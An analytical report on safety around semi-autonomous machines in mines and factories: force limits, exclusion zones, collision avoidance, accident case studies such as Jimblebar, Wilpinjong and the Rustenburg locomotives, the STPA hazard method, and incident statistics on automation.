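The combined mass is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. A chest counts as 40 kilograms with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the moving robot counts as 10 kilograms, the combined mass is 8 kilograms, and the limit of 280 newtons allows about 0.63 metres per second. A hand is stiffer but so light that the robot knocks it aside, and the same formula allows about 1.4 metres per second. This higher speed does not apply if the hand might get trapped.

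A job can meet the force limit and still be ruled out because the pressure is too high. A push of 50 newtons is mild when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but the pressure is a hundred times higher through a screwdriver tip of a tenth of a square centimetre. Rounding the edges or adding soft covers helps, but a screwdriver still has to be sharp enough to work. The 2025 edition requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures on the finished application, rather than rely on the manufacturer's figures for the arm.

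A heavy or fast robot, or one with a sharp tool, generally needs separation. Force limiting avoids the constant stopping that separation causes, but the robot has to be slow and light enough for a collision to be acceptable. A cell can combine the two by running the robot fast while nobody is near and slowing it to the force-limited speed when someone comes close.

### Zones in mines

ISO 10218 excludes underground use, and few of its methods would transfer directly to mining. Force limiting cannot protect people from a truck that weighs several hundred tonnes, so mines rely on keeping people and machines much farther apart than factories do.

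A loaded haul truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 11 metres per second. If it takes 1 second to react and then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, it needs roughly 52 metres to stop. On a wet road that halves its grip, it needs about 93 metres. A person can't reliably judge such distances from the roadside, and the truck's sensors may not detect someone early enough, so it is safer to keep people out of the truck's way.

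Underground mines use exclusion zones, usually closing off the tunnels in which machines drive themselves. Each entrance has a gate or a barrier of light beams, and opening the gate or crossing the beams stops every machine inside. A worker who needs to enter asks the control room to stop the machines, and often takes a key or attaches a personal lock that prevents a restart. The zones work much like a robot cell, but they can include long stretches of tunnel that nobody can check at a glance, so the control room has to track who has entered and left. Entering a zone to inspect one drawpoint can stop several loaders, so mines often divide the area into smaller zones.

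An open pit is too large to fence completely, so the boundaries of its exclusion zones are usually virtual lines on the control system's map. An autonomous truck stops rather than cross one. Signs, earth banks or barriers mark the entrances, but a virtual boundary can't stop a pickup with a driver. People may drive inside only in vehicles that carry satellite positioning and a radio, or when escorted by one. The control system sets a moving exclusion zone around each equipped vehicle, and autonomous trucks must not enter it.

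The control system also reserves a stretch of road ahead of each truck and doesn't assign it to any other truck. As the truck moves forward, it releases the road behind it and requests more ahead. A screen in each manned vehicle shows nearby trucks and their reserved paths, so a grader driver can see that an approaching truck is about to turn left. But the screen shows the truck's planned path, which may differ from its actual one, and the driver has to look at it in time. Later collisions show that these displays don't always keep trucks and manned vehicles apart.

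These controls all depend on radio, so an autonomous truck that loses contact stops after a short set time or at the end of its reserved path, depending on the system. A longer wait avoids needless halts at gaps in coverage, but at 40 kilometres per hour the truck travels another 11 metres on old information every second. The risk of hitting other autonomous trucks is fairly low because the control system won't send them into the reserved path. A manned vehicle may still enter it, so the truck continues to check for obstacles with its own radar and laser scanners, which don't need the radio. Teleoperated loaders also brake if the signal fails, because the operator can no longer control them.

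### Machines that overrule their drivers

Similar technology can take over from a driver in the cab. Collision-avoidance systems in mines typically do one or more of three things: show drivers what is nearby, advise them to slow down or turn, and brake if they don't. In September 2026, the measurement company Hexagon launched a new system for surface mines that can brake for the driver (Arnoldi, 2026, *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale*). Hexagon claims that the system helps prevent collisions, but a product launch is weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

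The person steering a remote-controlled continuous miner is often the one standing nearest to it, so the machine can be fitted with a system that guards against the operator's own mistakes. The machine generates a magnetic field, and a device on the operator's belt measures the field's strength, which rises as the operator gets closer. The machine first gives a warning, then stops moving, even if the operator is still commanding it to move.

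### The Rustenburg locomotives

Impala Platinum (Implats) runs a complex of underground mines near Rustenburg, South Africa, where locomotives with drivers haul ore in hopper wagons. *Implats confirms fatality at Impala Rustenburg shaft* (Bulbulia, 2019) reported that a worker died there in August 2019 when a loaded locomotive apparently failed to stop at the marked place before a tipping area and hit the rail carriage he was sitting on.

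In recent years the company has added equipment meant to prevent this kind of accident. Its spokesperson Johan Theron told Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, that the locomotives detect each other and that their drive cuts out when two get close, even if a driver wants to hit the other one.

On 24 July 2026 the equipment failed to prevent a fatal collision. *Implats Rustenburg temporarily suspends production following safety incidents* (Bulbulia, 2026) gives the account of the Association of Mineworkers and Construction Union (AMCU). Locomotive 437 derailed at a tipping point while hauling full hoppers. While a crew was trying to put one hopper back on the rails, locomotive 440 ran into it, and its driver died after being pinned against the tunnel wall. Another worker had died in a locomotive accident on 6 July, but much less is public about that accident. Implats suspended mining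 at the complex, which employs about 51,500 people.

The union asked why the detection system had not prevented the collision, and wanted the system's manufacturer included in the investigation. The system may have been broken or switched off. Theron asked whether the systems had been maintained and "initiated in the right way".

The system may also have worked as designed but not covered this situation. Daily Maverick describes one locomotive hitting another, but the union says it hit a hopper. If the sensors detect only other locomotives, a derailed hopper some distance from its own locomotive might not trigger them. The system may also only cut the drive, as Theron described, without applying the brakes. A train moving at 3 metres per second that slows by 0.1 metres per second every second will roll another 45 metres. It is also not public whether anyone had closed that stretch of track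 to other trains, which would have protected the crew even without working sensors.

South Africa's Mine Health and Safety Inspectorate began an investigation but does not appear to have published findings by early December 2026. Business Day's *Grim six months triggers week-long safety reset at Implats Rustenburg* (2026) quotes Implats's assurance that workers would return to rail equipment that had been "thoroughly reassessed and reverified". The company also said it would work with the manufacturer to improve the detection technology. According to Peyper's *Implats records nine fatalities in 15 months amid safety setbacks* (2026), the company's October report referred to "remnants of an at-risk safety culture", which doesn't explain why the locomotive kept moving.

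Dushendra Naidoo of the Minerals Council, the mining industry's association, told Daily Maverick that the main issue in rail accidents was human error, which he attributed to poor maintenance or understanding of the safety systems. If so, the error may have occurred during maintenance or training, long before the driver got into the cab.

The Council's figures show eight deaths involving rail equipment in South African mines in 2017, two each in 2023 and 2024, six in 2025 and four by late July 2026. The earlier decline fits the idea that the new systems help, but the numbers are small, and the recent rise suggests that installing them isn't enough.

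Equipment that detects other locomotives also does not protect people on foot. After a locomotive operator died at Harmony Gold's Mponeng mine later in 2026, AMCU called for systems that detect pedestrians, warn the driver and stop the locomotive automatically, according to Head Topics' *Harmony Gold reports ninth on-duty death in 2026 after locomotive operator killed* (2026).

### Which side should win

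For most factory and mining equipment, a sensible rule is that either the operator or the automated system can stop the machine, and neither can cancel the other's stop without a check. A mine loses some production if the operator stops the machine unnecessarily or the sensors mistake dust for a rock, but someone may die if the machine wrongly keeps going. The rule also means nobody has to work out in the moment whether the operator or the system has better information.

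Rail accidents lend some support to letting the machine overrule the driver. Global News' *‘Catastrophic collision’ narrowly averted between GO trains in 2024* describes a Canadian commuter train that passed a stop signal while its conductor was focused on a tablet and its driver was dealing with equipment problems. It entered a track with an oncoming train, and the two stopped about 167 metres apart. A system that brakes when the crew misses a signal would not have relied on the crew noticing in time. Canada's Transportation Safety Board has called for such systems for more than 25 years.

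Cancelling an automatic stop can be as dangerous as ignoring a signal. In 2022, three locomotives pushing a grain train up a hill in New South Wales came loose from it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found in *Collision between banking locomotives and grain train 5446, near Werris Creek* that the brakes came on automatically on both the locomotives and the train. The driver at the controls of the locomotives released the locomotives' brakes, and they ran into the back of the stopped train.

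If automatic stops were impossible to cancel, a false alarm could leave a truck stranded on a blind bend. It is better to require someone to find out why the machine stopped, and perhaps get a second person's agreement, before it moves again. The check has to be quick enough for people to tolerate. If a machine stops needlessly many times a shift, workers will be tempted to tape over a sensor or wedge a gate switch. The 2025 robot standard includes advice on preventing such tampering.

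The rule also wrongly assumes that stopping is always safe. A robot may stop while pressing someone against a table, so people need a way to move the arm without its motors. A stop can also be too sudden. In November 2023 a lift carrying 86 miners fell at the Rustenburg complex after its automatic emergency system failed to stop it, according to Business Day. Safety catches at the top of the shaft caught the counterweight, as designed. The lift halted almost instantly, and thirteen people died.

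The authority to stop a machine doesn't help if its brakes don't work. At Weipa in Queensland in 2019, the driver of an empty ore train tried several ways of braking, but the train didn't slow down and hit a line of wagons at about 37 kilometres per hour, according to the ATSB. Brake failure can also defeat an automatic system, which usually acts through the same brakes.

A manual backup can make up for a failed automatic system, but only if people know when to use it. In October 2024 a train in Wales slid past its stopping place on slippery rails and hit another train, killing a passenger. Its automatic equipment for dropping sand on the rails had failed because of blocked hoses and other faults. According to Lancefield's *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system*, investigators calculated that the train would have stopped in time if the driver had also pressed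 the emergency sander button. The driver had never used it and didn't recall any training on it, and a survey found that other drivers were also unclear about when to press it.

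## Accidents under shared control and how they came about

Most of the detailed public evidence about accidents with semi-autonomous mining machines comes from Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched internationally for incident reports and found detailed ones only there. Regulators in Western Australia and New South Wales publish accounts of serious accidents and near misses so that other mines can avoid repeating them. Factory accidents are often harder to reconstruct, and misleading versions of two well-known deaths have circulated widely.

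### The turning loop at Jimblebar

One night in August 2014, a control-room operator at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia sent a driverless truck to an excavator on the pit floor. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck had to turn right at an intersection and follow a loop to get under the excavator's bucket. A manned water cart, which sprays roads to keep the dust down, was coming the other way. The truck turned across its path and they collided. The crash badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the water cart's driver.

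The control-room operator had chosen the truck's route, and the truck did its own steering and braking. The control system's map included both the intersection and the loop. The water cart driver saw no sign of either, because nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or announced that trucks would use it. The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 kilometres per hour it couldn't stop in time.

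A screen in the water cart displayed the truck's intended path, so the driver could have known about the turn. WorkSafe WA lists the driver's incomplete awareness of the path as a contributory cause and the unmarked intersection as a direct one. That ranking seems fair, because someone driving at night has to look mostly at the road, and a signpost would have given them a reason to check the screen. The regulator also criticised how the mine planned and assigned new roads, which had let staff release a road in the software before anyone had prepared the real one.

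### The excavator at Wilpinjong

At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, semi-autonomous dozers pushed rock along parallel slots in an exclusion zone about 300 metres long. A manned excavator had to work in the same zone to clear the ground between the slots and a rock face called the highwall. The rules barred manned machines from any slot where a dozer was active. The excavator operator relied on a windrow, a low bank of loose rock, to see where the slots began.

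The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reconstructs the collision of 27 May 2019. At the start of the shift, the excavator operator saw a windrow behind slot 16. By the afternoon it was missing, and supervisors had not noticed. The dozers changed places so often that day that a windrow was an unreliable barrier anyway.

After lunch, the excavator operator discussed the rest of the shift with the instructor and the trainee who was supervising the dozers. The operator said that he would scrape loose rock off the highwall and then move south. Nobody mentioned where the three working dozers were. The operator thought they had all gone to the southern end during his break, but one was still in slot 16.

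The excavator operator started again at 1.30 p.m., working from north to south. About ten minutes later he passed the end of the windrow and entered slot 16, facing away from the dozer, and heaps of excavated rock had also blocked his view. The trainee had been watching a second dozer and had just switched to a third, which had stopped and needed attention. The dozer in slot 16, which was driving itself, finished a push, reversed toward its next starting point and hit the back of the excavator.

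The dozer was moving at about 7 kilometres per hour, according to a preliminary account, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019). It pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the highwall, then hit it several more times while trying to reach its programmed position. The software stopped the dozer only after its tracks had slipped for five seconds, about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator operator's only way to stop the dozer was to call for a stop by radio. He tried, but he was on the wrong channel and other people were talking. He was unhurt, but he needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder.

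The zone had two virtual fences. The outer one raised an alarm when a vehicle with a tracking device crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave. Neither fence could prevent a collision between two machines that were both supposed to be inside. The excavator's tracking device was broken, so the trainee couldn't see its position on a screen. A working device still would not have set off the alarm, because the excavator never crossed the outer fence. Cameras covering the whole area might have helped, but nobody had reset them that day.

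The mine had considered fitting collision avoidance to manned machines and decided it was not reasonably practicable. It had increased its fleet of semi-autonomous dozers from one in 2015 to four in 2018 without assessing whether the extra traffic required more protection. It had also switched to a smaller excavator, whose cab was at about the same height as the heavy ripping equipment on the back of a dozer.

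After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that gives a warning when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops it at 20 metres. At 7 kilometres per hour, a dozer takes about ten seconds to cover 20 metres, so the system would probably have prevented the accident. Everyone who enters the zone now also carries a device that stops every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres.

The regulator reports that with these systems the mine no longer needs windrows (banks of rock) inside the zone. Doing without them seems questionable, because the excavator's tracking device was out of order on the day of the accident and its replacement could fail too. The mine now checks the new systems before work starts, but a windrow would still act as a barrier if a system failed during a shift.

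### Boarding two stationary trucks

In December 2019, two operators at another Western Australian mine were about to climb into two stationary driverless trucks when the trucks drove forward. Nobody was hurt. DMIRS, the state department that then regulated mining, explains how it happened in *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021).

A trailer providing wireless coverage had failed, and both trucks had stopped. Staff assumed the trucks had lost contact with the control system, so they sent the two operators to drive them away manually. They also gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area, believing that no truck there could start by itself.

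In fact the trucks had never lost contact. Other vehicles nearby had, and the control system had placed a "safety bubble", a small exclusion zone, around them. The bubble kept the trucks in "exception" mode, in which a truck brakes and waits. When somebody deactivated the last of the vehicles that had lost contact, the bubble disappeared. The trucks returned to autonomous mode, sounded their horns twice and set off to carry out their last command. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the second truck's way.

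The operators should have approached only trucks in suspended mode, which do not restart by themselves. A truck in exception mode is also stationary, but it may move as soon as the reason for waiting goes away. Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but neither operator looked at them. DMIRS suggests that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the danger. The trucks also could not detect that someone was about to board.

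The person who deactivated the last vehicle probably did not know that this would release the trucks. According to DMIRS, one cause was that people could override functions designed as critical safety controls. It called for procedures that define the states in which a truck is safe to approach and make them recognisable in the field. It also suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control so that no one has to approach them.

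### The disputed collision at Christmas Creek

On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia reversed into a parked truck. According to a news account quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the driverless truck stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. When the connection returned, its laser scanner detected the parked truck and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed.

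Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the collision resulted from "any failure of the autonomous system" (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). The company was converting 100 trucks to driverless operation at the time, so it had good reason to reassure people. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some kind of communication error between the truck and the control room. After a separate collision that March, AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reported that the regulator was still discussing the investigation's findings with Fortescue.

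The news account doesn't include the most important detail, why the truck moved after detecting an obstacle. The software may have lost track of the parked truck when the connection came back. Or someone in the control room may have dismissed the obstacle as a false alarm and told the truck to continue. In that case Gaines could be right that no part of the system failed, even though the system and the people running it still caused a collision.

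### Kenji Urada and the waiting robot

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died in July 1981. Popular accounts often call him the first person killed by a robot. According to these accounts, he climbed over a safety fence while the robot was running, and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine.

The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* lists Robert Williams as the first person killed by a robot. In 1979, he was fetching a part from a storage bin for Ford in Michigan when a robot's arm hit him in the head.

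The rest of the story is doubtful too. In *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a history of Japan's special rules for robots, Fujimori (藤森) says Urada was servicing equipment next to the robot because something had gone wrong with it. The robot's arm pinned him from behind and ruptured his internal organs. Fujimori cites this as an example of a common type of accident, in which someone goes in to deal with a fault and the robot suddenly resumes normal work.

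*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982) describes an accident that closely resembles Urada's, though it doesn't name the victim. A worker found a fault in a shaving machine, which finishes metal parts and was linked to a robot. He switched off the link, adjusted the machine by hand and switched the link on again. The robot had been waiting behind him, and its arm extended fully and crushed him.

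If this was Urada, the robot did not go out of control. He probably gave it the signal it was waiting for when he restored the link. He does not climb a fence in either account, and "grinding machine" may just be a loose translation of "shaving machine".

Kawaguchi and colleagues, at a Japanese government laboratory, saw why this type of accident was likely to happen again. They listed seven ways in which a robot can come to a stop, including an emergency stop, a pause and the end of its program. Two are especially deceptive because the robot is still in automatic mode and something other than a person can start it. In one, the robot is waiting for a condition, such as a signal from another machine, and in the other, it is holding a position as part of its program.

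Another worker in their study climbed onto a conveyor to remove a defective part while a loading robot was stationary. He apparently triggered a limit switch when he lifted the part, and the robot's arm pinned him. Like the robot, the trucks that drove off in Western Australia 38 years later were stationary only until a condition changed.

### The packing plant in South Korea

On 7 November 2023, a robot that placed boxes of bell peppers on pallets crushed a man against a conveyor belt at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one was working properly.

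The first reports blamed the robot. The Korea Times (2023), citing the news agency Yonhap, reported that it had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. A police official contradicted this a day later, according to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023). The official said the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that camera footage showed the man approaching while carrying a box, which had probably triggered the arm.

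The official's version is more plausible, although he spoke anonymously and the investigation had only just begun. It also implies a different remedy. The robot needed a better sensor if it mistook a man for a box, but if it correctly detected a box that he was holding, better box detection would not have protected the man. He needed something that kept the arm still, or at least slow, while he was within its reach. The enabling switch and reduced-speed manual mode exist for this kind of work, but the early reports do not make clear whether he had them.

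The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that police thought human error was more likely to blame than the machine, but both could be to blame. Carrying a box to the robot may have been a mistake, but the setup was still dangerous if one box could set off a powerful arm next to the person testing the robot.

These accidents often happen during maintenance and inspection. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed robot accidents in Japan and found that the most common cause was people entering the robot's working area for such work. CBS News reports that another robot in South Korea seriously injured a worker who was examining it that March at a car parts factory in Gunsan.

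### Mistaking the mode or the boundary

The operators who tried to board the trucks made a mode error, which means acting as if a machine were in a different mode from the one it is in. Urada may have made one too, if he thought a waiting robot was switched off. People can also change the mode by accident. In 2014 a "check driver" riding in an autonomous truck to calibrate it apparently switched it to manual without meaning to. Fifteen seconds later the truck drove up onto a windrow.

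Haight and Burgess-Limerick also looked at American mining data for 2010 to 2020 and found 76 cases that seemed to involve automation. None involved automated mining machines, and some turned out to have little to do with automation. But in most cases, someone bumped a control between manual and automatic, or switched it wrongly because they didn't know which mode was on. These cases involved ordinary equipment such as conveyors and automatic doors, so mode errors are not limited to advanced machines.

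A boundary-entry error happens when a person or machine enters a space reserved for the other. At Wilpinjong, the excavator operator crossed a boundary he couldn't see. At Jimblebar, the water cart driver entered a truck's reserved path at an intersection that existed only on the map. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents with automated equipment in a Western Australian database. In 18 of them, a manned vehicle got into an autonomous truck's path, and seven of those 18 ended in a collision.

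Machines also cross boundaries, usually because someone has drawn them wrongly. In May 2018, staff at a Western Australian mine updated the virtual boundary of an autonomous drill so that it could move to another area. The drill relied on the new boundary, which was incorrect, and drove past a line of correctly placed cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a manned drill.

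A physical boundary can have gaps too. The CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes the death of an American die-casting worker in 1984. The robot's enclosure had a safety rail and a gate with an interlock, but there was an open gap of 32 inches (81 centimetres) beside the gate and another of 19 inches at the other end. The worker either climbed the rail or walked through a gap, neither of which would trigger the interlock. Nobody knows for certain why he went in.

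### Divided attention and too much trust

In several of these accidents, the person had access to information that would have prevented the accident but was looking at something else. The Wilpinjong trainee had small camera views of the dozer in slot 16 but was dealing with a different dozer. Drivers in Western Australian pits had similar trouble with the screens that show where the trucks are going. One drove into an intersection while concentrating on a screen mounted between the front seats, outside the normal field of view. Another couldn't find a truck's path on the display and was deciding whether to zoom out when the truck's headlights turned toward him. Both vehicles stopped within about 10 metres of the truck.

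Better displays would help, but a driver can read the screen and still misjudge the situation. In March 2016, a water cart operator saw an approaching autonomous truck on the screen, decided there was enough room and carried on. The truck braked as soon as it detected the cart, but its wheels locked and it slid into the cart.

People may also take risks because they expect the machine to stop. In January 2018 a light vehicle failed to give way to an autonomous truck at an intersection. The truck braked, and the vehicle passed less than 10 metres in front of it. The driver didn't report the incident, which was found only in replays of the truck's data. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop, since it's hard to overlook a haul truck that close. This is a guess, but relying on the truck to stop is dangerous because a truck that reliably stops on a dry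 road may not stop in time on a wet one.

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) found a human aspect in every failure mode it identified as coming with automation. The people concerned include those who drew the boundary, released the road, chose the position of the screen or decided against collision avoidance. Most of them were nowhere near the machine at the time of the collision, so these accidents cannot all be put down to careless workers.

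### When no part has failed

Engineers often look for hazards by asking how each of a machine's components could fail and what would happen next. This is a sensible way to find weak brakes or unreliable sensors, and it was especially useful for early robots, which broke down often. In a 1981 survey cited by Kawaguchi and colleagues, three quarters of the robots ran for less than 1,000 hours on average between failures.

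The method works less well when every component functions as intended, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick say was the case in an accident in Western Australia in October 2018. An autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp, and staff created a single lane so that other trucks could pass. A worker who came to recover the stopped truck started it and drove it manually up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck did not broadcast its position immediately, so the passing truck's control system had no record of it there. Nothing in the cab warned the driver about the delay, and he couldn't see the other truck coming from behind.

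Accidents can also happen when nobody gives a necessary command. In March 2019, two autonomous trucks collided at Jimblebar after heavy rain, when an empty truck lost its grip and slid out of its lane into a loaded one. The trucks can't detect a wet road, so they needed a command to slow down. According to AMSJ, BHP said it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had changed so suddenly.

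System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards by looking for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, whether or not anything has broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that safety depends on control.

The analysis has four steps, which the boarding incident can illustrate. First, the analysts decide what to prevent. Here the loss would be an injury or death, and the hazard is a truck that moves while someone is near it or climbing aboard.

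Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can command each part of the system and what information comes back. In this case, staff could send people to the trucks, suspend the trucks and deactivate other vehicles. The control system could hold or release the trucks. Information came back through screens, the radio and the lights on the trucks.

The third step is to take each command and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. All four appear in the boarding incident:

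| How a command can be unsafe | What happened in the boarding incident |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Nobody suspended the trucks before the operators approached |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | Someone deactivated the last vehicle while the operators were beside the trucks |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff sent the operators out before establishing which mode the trucks were in |
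| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The hold on the trucks ended when the bubble disappeared, although people were still close by |

The last step in Leveson's method is to work out why a controller would give an unsafe command or leave out a necessary one. This involves looking closely at what each controller believes about the system and the information behind that belief. The staff believed that the trucks had lost contact and couldn't start. A truck that has lost contact and a truck waiting for another vehicle both stand still, so the staff needed a clear signal to tell them apart, and they either didn't have one or didn't notice it.

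The analysis's requirements follow from these findings. For example, nobody may approach a truck until it is suspended, and deactivating a vehicle must not release a truck until someone has confirmed that the area is clear. The control system could enforce the second rule by itself, which would protect people who had misunderstood the modes.

An analysis of each component separately would probably have started with the communications trailer, the only part that had clearly failed. When the trailer fails, the trucks stop, which looks safe. The obvious improvement is a backup trailer, and DMIRS did ask for more robust networks. Such changes would make these stoppages rarer without making a waiting truck safer to board.

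This example makes STPA look better than it is, because finding the unsafe command is much easier after the incident than before it. A large mine has many commands to check, and STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is, so the mine still has to decide which ones to deal with first. The method also depends on the analysts thinking of the right circumstances. Hassall and colleagues tried STPA and three other methods on automated mining equipment in 2022. They found hazardous interactions between people and machines with all four, but each method had weaknesses, and they suggested combining them.

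Older methods can also find these hazards if analysts consider more than broken parts. Kawaguchi and colleagues used fault tree analysis, which works backward from an accident through the combinations of events that could cause it. They included unsafe actions by people as well as faults in the robot. In 1982 they warned that a robot waiting for a signal was not safe to approach.

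## Whether semi-autonomous machines have made work safer

Semi-autonomous machines have probably made mining and factory work safer overall, mainly because fewer people now work close to danger. It is much less certain that the machines have fewer accidents than the people they replaced. Testing this requires comparing rates, such as incidents per hour of driving with and without automation, because individual accidents don't show how many others would have happened with a driver in the cab. Only a few mines have published such rates, and the mining companies supplied most of the data.

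### The fall in incidents at Jimblebar

The most detailed comparison comes from the Jimblebar mine, which replaced its manual trucks with driverless ones over several years. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, found 998 truck incidents in the mine's own database for the financial years 2014 to 2018. The rate fell by 91%, from 589 incidents per million hours driven to 51. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* and a later article in the trade magazine Skillings repeat this result.

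The rate fell unevenly. It rose to 858 in the second year, was still 540 in the fourth, and then dropped by nine tenths in a single year. In the study's averages for the whole period, driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, only about 11% fewer than the 968 for manual trucks.

These two sets of figures are inconsistent. The average for all trucks over the five years was 921, which is higher than the rate in any single year. That can't happen if both calculations use the same incidents and hours, so the hours were most likely counted in two different ways. Driverless trucks did better in both sets, but the size of the improvement depends on which set is right, so the 91% figure warrants more caution than it usually gets.

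The types of incident are more informative than the totals. The averages imply about 585,000 hours of manual driving and 499,000 hours of driverless operation, so the counts are roughly comparable:

| Type of incident | Manual trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 | 3 |
| Haul truck failing to give way to another | 74 | 0 |
| Contact with another machine, such as an excavator | 135 | 33 |
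| Truck sliding or leaving its lane | 20 | 190 |
| System detecting a possible collision | No such category | 135 |

Injuries almost disappeared. Heavy loading, rough roads and long hours in the seat had hurt many of the drivers' backs, necks or shoulders. The three remaining injuries happened during refuelling, testing and fault-finding. One technician put a hand into a spinning laser scanner that looked stationary.

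The large number of driverless trucks leaving their lanes partly reflects a real weakness in the trucks. Wet and slippery roads contributed to 27% of the driverless incidents, while road conditions of all kinds contributed to only 6% of the manual ones. Driverless trucks also slid when they lost their network connection and stopped immediately. Early on, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour would brake abruptly on reaching a 20-kilometre-per-hour zone.

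But the comparison is also biased against the driverless trucks. Their control system has the lane's exact position and can record every departure from it. A driver who drifted slightly wide and corrected it would have had little reason to file a report. Likewise, many of the 135 possible collisions that the system detected might have gone unnoticed with manual trucks.

Another reporting problem had the opposite effect. Pascoe and colleagues found that staff had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" impacts instead of "safety", presumably because nobody had been in the cab, so a search of the safety records alone missed them. A company that compares only its safety reports before and after automation could therefore find an improvement that comes partly from a change in how incidents are filed.

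### Other figures from mines

Rio Tinto's autonomous surface sites had about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours, roughly a tenth of the 2.76 at its manual sites, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. They warn that most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so the two groups may differ in more than autonomy. The manual sites may have narrower roads or different weather, or may report near misses differently.

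Rates this low are also based on few events. At 0.27 near misses per million hours, ten million hours of driving would produce about three, so one or two unreported ones would change the result noticeably. Jimblebar's rates are more than a hundred times higher than Rio Tinto's for both kinds of truck, but the rates shouldn't be compared because Jimblebar counted all truck incidents and Rio Tinto counted only near misses.

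AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* reports a similar claim by a BHP executive, who was explaining to investors why the company was speeding up its automation. The executive said autonomous trucks at Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than BHP's non-autonomous mines, which is again a comparison between different mines. BHP also reported that events that could have killed someone at its iron ore mines in Western Australia fell by 65% between 2018 and 2022. It credited automation with only part of the fall, and it was also introducing anti-collision equipment.

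Safety improved on average, but incidents still occurred. Mining Magazine's *BHP's Jimblebar briefly suspended* reports that the mine stopped production for several hours after a "string of low-level safety incidents". The stoppage came after the period that Pascoe and colleagues studied.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 incidents in the Western Australian database, dating from January 2010 to May 2021. The incidents come from many mines, but they include only those that companies had to report. Of the 61, 53 involved trucks and eight involved drill rigs. In 18 incidents, a manned vehicle entered a truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost traction, and in two of those it slid into another driverless truck.

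The database does not include hours of operation, and the number of driverless trucks in the state grew from a handful to several hundred during those years. The 61 incidents therefore can't show whether the trucks were safer than manual ones or became safer over time. They are more useful for showing that the remaining danger is largely where people still drive among the trucks.

Some of the 61 incidents are weak evidence about automation. Three happened while a person was driving the truck. In another, lightning struck an empty driverless truck, and an exploding tyre damaged the cab. A driver on board could have been badly hurt, so this incident supports the case for automation.

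Komatsu's *AHS and Safety*, a promotional article, says there have been zero injuries related to autonomous haul trucks since 2008. This is wrong for the industry as a whole, because the 2014 collision at Jimblebar slightly injured the water cart's driver, but it may be true of Komatsu's own trucks.

A record without deaths would also be fairly weak evidence that driverless trucks are safer. Pascoe and colleagues cite only five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012, when nearly all of the state's trucks had drivers. If trucks with drivers cause a death every two or three years, a much smaller driverless fleet could easily go many years without one, even if it were no safer.

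Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from semi-autonomous underground loaders. They attribute this at least partly to exclusion zones, which can fail. In some incidents, someone activated automated equipment in a closed area while people were still at another working face.

All these mining figures are getting old. The Jimblebar study ends in 2018, the regulator's data end in 2021, and the company comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. Driverless fleets have since grown severalfold, and more than half of the trucks are now in China, where the roads, trucks and reporting rules may be quite different from Australia's.

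### Deaths and injuries around factory robots

The main American count of deaths for factories is Layne (2023), *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*. Layne searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, with seven in the first six years and seven to nine in each five-year period after that.

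Annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. A steady number of deaths therefore suggests that the risk per robot fell, but Layne doesn't calculate a rate, and the worldwide figure is only a rough guide to US installations.

The count is also probably too low, as Layne acknowledges, because "robot" has no agreed definition and some of the descriptions were very short. NIOSH researchers had earlier identified at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to EHS Today. That is 20 more deaths in two fewer years, so the choice of definition matters more than any trend in the data. Layne's count remains the standard one, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024, updated October 2026) still cites it.

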